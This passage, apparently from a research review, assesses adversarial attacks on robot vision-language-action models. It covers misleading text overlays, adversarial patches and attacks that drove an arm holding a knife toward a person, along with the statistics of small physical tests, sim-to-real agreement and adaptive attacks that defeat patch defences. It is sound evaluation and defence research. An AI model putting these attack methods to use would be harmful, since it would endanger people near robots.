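A visual attack scores by making the robot fail, while an instruction attack scores when the robot carries on as if the request made sense. In the first row, the text attack scores 57 per cent and the instruction attack 76 per cent. If both scores counted lost successes, the instruction attack would get only 24 per cent. Misleading text did more damage in all three rows by that measure. (Two of the published instruction scores, for OpenVLA's choice of paintings, also don't match the formula.)

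The instruction results suggest that OpenVLA often does the usual task when the request no longer makes sense, which fits Fei and colleagues' evidence that instructions have little effect on what many models do. However, the score is a crude measure of safety, because a robot that refuses an impossible request and asks what the person meant gets the same score as one that knocks everything off the table. A safety measure should count refusals, harmless failures and damage separately.

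In the task of choosing paintings, misleading text reduced OpenVLA's successes by 16 to 20 per cent and π0's by 27 to 41 per cent, with 64 episodes for each type of attack. The driving tests measured errors in a predicted path and did not involve a moving car.

Software overlaid the text on the image, so unlike a real label, it didn't have to work from different angles and distances. The benchmark also used the most effective of several altered instructions, so the result shows a bad case rather than an average one. A control with harmless text of the same size would be a useful addition. Misleading text can also cause delays. When OpenVLA completed a task despite the text, it needed about 21 more steps on average, which in a real kitchen would mean more time moving near people.

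### Counting danger separately

Huang and colleagues measure whether anyone would have been hurt, which *VLA-RISK* and *One Patch, Many Policies* do not. They took three rules from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The robot must keep a dangerous tool a minimum distance from any person, it must not move its arm or what it carries too fast, and it must not touch forbidden objects. Software checks whether the robot follows these rules throughout each simulated run.

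The attacks were tested on two robot models, Baku and ACT, across nine tasks with 20 runs each. They altered every camera frame and relied on full knowledge of the model. The results for two of the tasks show why task success is a poor measure of safety.

| Model and task | Runs that broke a safety rule | Task successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Baku, apple onto plate | 70% | 20% |
| Baku, cup onto plate | 10% | 20% |
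| ACT, apple onto plate | 60% | 100% |
| ACT, cup onto plate | 20% | 100% |

The attacks reduced Baku's success rate by the same proportion in both tasks, but Baku broke the safety rule seven times as often with the apple as with the cup. ACT never completed the cup task under attack, but it broke the rule in only a fifth of runs.

Averaged over both models, the robot under attack broke a rule in 72 per cent of runs with dangerous tools, 52 per cent of runs that involved handing over or placing things near people, and 50 per cent of runs where the risk was hitting objects. The paper's introduction instead gives 52, 67 and 50 per cent. The paper doesn't report how often the robot broke rules without the attack, so the increase caused by the attack is unknown.

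In a physical test, a UR3 robot arm holding a knife pointed it at a nearby person and approached them in 4 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 12 to 74 per cent. The researchers had attacked recorded camera images and then replayed the resulting movements on the arm, so the test was not closed-loop.

*RedVLA* (2026) tests the safety of six VLA models by adding hazards to ordinary LIBERO scenes, without altering any images. It records safety and task success separately, and treats damage to objects and harm to the surroundings as separate kinds of risk. Testing this way is closer to what most households need, because a person can accidentally leave a hazard beside a robot.

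### What stops the arm

A robot's safety doesn't have to depend on its vision model. A separate controller can limit the arm's speed and force, or stop it when it touches something or a sensor detects a person nearby. According to the trade publication The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes the rules from ISO/TS 15066. The machine-safety company IBF Solutions lists three ways for people and robots to work together under the standard: the person guides the arm by hand, the robot keeps its distance, or the robot limits its force so that contact is tolerable.

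Keeping a distance requires a calculation. In simplified form, the minimum separation between person and robot is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + m$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $v_r$ is the arm's speed, $t_r$ is the time the system needs to react, and $t_s$ is the time the arm needs to stop. The arm travels a distance $b$ while braking, and $m$ is a margin for measurement errors and outstretched hands. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second, which reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. The separation must be at least 0.89 metres plus the margin. If the arm moves at a quarter of that speed and brakes equally hard, 0.31 metres plus the margin is enough.

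An adversarial patch doesn't affect this protection if a separate laser scanner detects the person. But if the same camera and network are used both to control the arm and to detect people, one attack could disrupt both functions. Force limits have a different weakness, in that the same push is far more dangerous with a knife than with a padded gripper. A force produces 100 times as much pressure on a square millimetre of skin as on a square centimetre.

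The standard calls for an assessment of each application. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) includes a section on the risk of contact between moving parts and operators. According to the US standards body ANSI, the other part of the standard now includes some cybersecurity requirements and a method for measuring the maximum force of certain robots. But ISO 10218-2 does not cover consumer products, healthcare, or service robots that the public can reach (ISO, 2025), so it does not apply to a robot arm in a family kitchen. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

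The attack benchmarks mostly leave out these protections. *ANNIE* uses safety limits to score a run but describes no separate controller that would stop the arm at those limits. Its violation rates show how often the attacked model would need to be stopped, which helps in designing the protection, but they don't measure how often people would be injured. *ANNIE* also measures how smooth the attacked movements are, because a sudden jerk might trigger an acceleration limit and a smooth approach might not.

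Evaluators could test each attack with and without the protections. Suppose the arm comes too close to a person in 50 of 100 runs without the protections, and with them, a scanner stops it in time in 49 of those 50. That leaves 49 failed tasks and one dangerous run. A company would still have a reliability problem, but a much smaller safety problem than readers would infer from the 50 per cent rate alone.

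### Simulation and full knowledge

A fair objection is that most of these attacks took place in simulation, with full knowledge of the model, or both. OpenVLA failed every time in simulation with the strongest patch, but about 43 per cent of the time on a real arm with the printed patch. When Huang and colleagues computed their attack on a substitute for ACT, the attack's success rate fell from 50 to 10 per cent, no better than pushing the arm in random directions.

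The objection about knowledge has weakened since then. *One Patch, Many Policies* shows that a patch can work on four models the attacker never examined. Many robot builders start from a public VLA model and adapt it, so an attacker can compute a patch on the public version. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports success in simulation and on real robots when the attacker sees only the start of a run. But the attacker in *One Patch, Many Policies* still knew the camera positions and the layout of the simulated scenes, and all five models could already do the LIBERO tasks.

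The objection about simulation remains strong. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but the main text gives no success rate. The rates from the UR10e and UR3 tests were published without matching control runs. The simulated kitchens also leave out people, who can notice a brightly coloured square under the soup and remove it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tries to avoid this with natural-looking patches, and *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes navigation attacks that adjust a patch's transparency to blend it into an object.

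Someone in the room who only wants the robot to fail can put a towel over its camera. An adversarial patch is worth the effort if it works after the attacker has left, looks harmless, or makes the robot do something worse than stop. Physical tests should therefore leave the patch in place while other people use the robot, and record whether those people notice it and how close the robot's arm comes to them.

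## How far the test results can be trusted

Physical tests are usually small. Someone has to drive a car back to the start or put a bowl back on the table between attempts, so a test may stop after three or ten runs. Small tests can rule some things out, but often much less than readers might assume from the percentages.

### What three runs can establish

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of $p$ and each run is independent of the others. It fails $n$ times in a row with a probability of $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit for $p$ is the rate at which that would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

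$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For three failures in a row, this one-sided 95 per cent limit is 63 per cent.

| Failures in a row | True success rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

By the same calculation, an attack that succeeds in all three of three attempts may have a true success rate as low as 37 per cent.

In the road tests of traffic sign attacks, each combination of car, sign and pattern worked either in all three trials or in none. Wang and colleagues write that they could not calculate statistical significance for single combinations because identical results have no variance. That is true of tests that divide by the standard deviation, but the limit above doesn't need a variance, and it is 63 per cent for each of the 28 combinations that never worked.

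Pooling those 28 combinations gives 84 failures in a row. That puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3.5 per cent, but only if all the combinations have the same true rate, and the two patterns that worked every time are a good reason to doubt that. For conclusions about other cars, the sample is just four models, one of which was vulnerable. Even if those four were a random sample of the market, the share of vulnerable models could be anywhere from 0.6 to 81 per cent.

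More runs would help, but they take a long time. Three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours per car, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 runs with each would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change.

*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, puts the uncertainty of a success rate near 50 per cent at about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials and 10 points after 100. Comparing two systems takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, it takes about 356 independent trials per system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that after 20 trials each, a system leading by 18 points still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one. A sequential test can reduce the number of trials by letting testers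 stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* cites one that needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials.

### 150 frames and four products

A video seems to offer an easy way out, since five seconds of it contain 150 frames. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so their results tend to agree. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of any two frames in a video, $n$ frames are worth about

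$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent observations. With 150 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is $150/75.5$, or about two. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves only nine. Filming for longer hardly helps, because the result can never exceed $1/\rho$. Filming more often does. If the tester sets up the scene afresh 15 times and keeps ten frames from each video, the same 150 frames are worth about 27 observations.

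In the unmanned-store study by Na and colleagues, the 69.1 per cent success rate for hiding snacks is an average over five products, with one 150-frame video of each. If all 750 frames were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way. If frames from the same video had a correlation of 0.5, the 750 frames would provide about as much information as ten independent observations, and the margin would be 29 points. The study doesn't report the correlation, so 0.5 is an assumption, but the frames in each video are probably similar because little changes in front of a fixed camera in five seconds.

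The evidence from the control is even weaker, because the noise patch was tested in only one video of one snack. The patch hardly ever hid the snack, but if the video counts as two observations, both failures to hide the product, the upper limit on the patch's success rate is 78 per cent.

Robot test results also depend on each other when one task leads into the next. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, each job starts from whatever state the last one left behind. The paper therefore recommends counting whole runs rather than single jobs, or at least allowing for the dependence between jobs.

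Several test photographs can also show the same product. In the shopping-platform study by Liu and colleagues, each of the 80 pictures showed one of four products. Taobao recognised 45 of the pictures with patches. This could mean that it recognised each product about half the time, or that it always recognised two of the products and almost never recognised the other two. The paper doesn't give results for each product, so readers can't tell which happened.

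We couldn't conclude much about a fifth product in either case. Even if the patch had worked on all four, it might work on as few as 47 per cent of products. Liu and colleagues also tested four products that were not in the dataset they had used to compute the patch, and Taobao recognised 42 of 64 patched pictures. Eight products are better than four, but the paper doesn't report how well Taobao recognised the second group without patches.

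### Comparing simulated and real robots

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, so the sample is large enough. The results may still differ from those in the real world, so researchers test the same systems in both settings and compare the success rates, mainly with two measures. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the real success rates rise in a straight line with the simulated ones. The Spearman correlation uses only the systems' rankings and is 1 if they are identical in both settings.

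Spearman treats all ranking mistakes alike, although swapping two almost equal systems does little harm. Many robot studies therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\, v_{ij}$$

$R_i$ is the real success rate of system $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator ranks $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. The measure is the largest difference in real success rate between each system and any system it is misranked against, averaged over the $N$ systems.

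In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a cheap robot arm and tested five systems on the same 45 arrangements of objects, both in simulation and on the real arm. None of the systems had trained on real data from that setup. The first system in the table is a language model that writes control code and uses Galaxea 0.5 for grasping.

| System | Simulation | Real arm | Difference (points) |
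|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The rankings are identical, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But the simulated rates are 21 points too high on average. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, reports this average difference separately as the mean bias error. It needs a separate measure because subtracting 20 points from every simulated rate would leave both correlations unchanged.

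If the simulator overstates the success of system $i$ by $b_i$, so that the simulated rate is $S_i = R_i + b_i$, then

$$S_i - S_j = (R_i - R_j) + (b_i - b_j)$$

An error that affects two systems equally cancels out when they are compared. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) proves a more general version of this for learned simulators. In Hickok's test, the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and robots kept moving it out of place. This lowered the real success rates of several systems without changing their ranking.

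The errors were far from cancelling out completely, because they ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points. The order of the bottom two systems is also uncertain. π0.5 succeeded in eight real attempts and MolmoAct2 in seven, so two more successes for MolmoAct2 would have reversed their order. Hickok gives a 95 per cent interval for the MMRV of 0 to 0.169, and treats the result as evidence about rankings only. The simulator can help someone choose between these systems, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether π0.5 is good enough for a job, because it put the success rate at 49 per cent when the real rate was 18.

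Simulators can be too pessimistic as well. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used a video generator to predict what a robot's cameras would see. When checked against more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator ranked eight versions of a robot model well but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes to the scene would most harm the best version's performance. Extra soft toys mattered least, a coloured cloth more and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, but these figures cover only four kinds of change.

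Other recent studies report even closer agreement. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes from videos of real ones and found a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 over seven tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 for eight robot models. In all of these papers, the researchers tested their own simulators.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead compared three existing simulators, using five VLA models and 1,115 real attempts. It is the most useful of these studies for judging robustness tests because it made the comparison separately for each kind of disturbance. The table gives Spearman correlations.

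| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image (blur, contrast, light) | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Layout | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.50 | – | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the models perfectly when the instruction changed, but its ranking was useless when the image changed. A simulator that works for one disturbance may therefore not work for another. Similarly, simulated rain was a better guide for lidar than for cameras. Layout changes did far more harm than unfamiliar objects in VLA-Arena, but unfamiliar objects did more harm on real robot arms, so an engineer who relied on the simulator would have fixed the less serious weakness first.

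Some of the disagreement may come from chance in the real tests rather than from the simulators. Each real success rate is based on only 45 attempts per model for each disturbance, five at each of nine tasks, so it is uncertain by up to 15 percentage points either way. If the real ranking is partly due to chance, even a perfect simulator would fail to match it.

A tester can also combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to get valid confidence intervals from this combination. In one such method, the tester runs some scenes both in reality and in simulation, uses the paired results to measure the simulator's bias, and corrects the simulated average. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that this method saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the paired results agree closely,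 and none when they are almost unrelated.

### Attacking the defence

Tests of defences have a different weakness, which more trials can't fix. A defence usually adds a step, such as a filter that cleans the picture before it reaches the network. If the tester uses patches computed without that step, the defence may work only because nobody has tried to get round it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and computes a new patch with the step included. The attack counts as a success only if it gets past the whole system.

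Local gradient smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues published in 2019, is one patch defence that failed this way. Patches tend to pack sharp changes in brightness into a small area, so the method finds and smooths such areas before the network classifies the image. It worked well against existing patches. The researchers also tried an attack meant for defences of this type, and reported that their method resisted it far better than its rivals did. A year later, in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang and colleagues easily broke it with patches that took the smoothing into account.

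So one unsuccessful adaptive attack is not enough either, and the same caution applies to X-Detect, the checkout alarm whose designers could not find a patch that evaded it. If $s(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$, $A$ is the set of attacks the tester tried and $s^{*}$ is the rate of the best possible attack, then

$$\max_{a \in A} s(a) \le s^{*}$$

Trying another attack can reveal more failures but can't undo those already found. The survey of robustness assessment by Wang and colleagues therefore describes attack tests as giving an upper bound on robustness. A tester should report the attacker's best result across all the attacks tried, including ordinary ones that ignore the defence, and say how much effort went into finding a better one.

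### A reporting standard

Each item in this standard prevents a particular mistake in reading the results.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions, such as speed, light, distance and software version | Applying the result where nobody has tested it |
| What the attacker knew about the model and any defence | Taking a worst case for a likely one, or an untested defence for a strong one |
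| Results with a control patch | Blaming the pattern for the effect of covering the object |
| Number of independent trials, and of different cars, products or rooms | Counting 150 similar frames as 150 tests |
| System-level outcome, such as missed stops, wrong bills or contact with a person | Assuming that every recognition error causes an accident or a loss |
| Confidence interval and how it was calculated | Reading "none in three" as "never" |
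| Results for each condition | Overlooking a condition in which the system nearly always fails |

Wang and colleagues report that they ran their road tests at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, with light levels of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Their formulas predict that hiding a sign would be easier at 30 mph.

The method used to calculate a confidence interval matters most in small tests. For four successes in ten trials, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports an interval of 17 to 69 per cent, using a common approximation called the Wilson method. The exact method, which *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) uses for its robot trials, gives 12 to 74 per cent for the same result.

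A report on a stop-sign patch could meet the whole standard in a few lines. Suppose a tester uses a public detector to compute one patch. The tester then drives one car model towards the sign at 30 mph on a dry test track, making 60 separate approaches with the patch and 60 with a plain sticker. The car has no special defence against patches.

| Condition | Missed stops, patch | 95% interval | Missed stops, plain sticker | 95% interval |
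|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3 of 40 | 2–20% | 2 of 40 | 1–17% |
| Night | 15 of 20 | 51–91% | 1 of 20 | 0–25% |
| All | 18 of 60 | 19–43% | 3 of 60 | 1–14% |

The overall rate of 30 per cent doesn't reflect the results for either night or day. At night the pattern clearly works on this car, but by day the test can't show whether its effect differs from that of a plain sticker. Any claim about other cars would require testing them.
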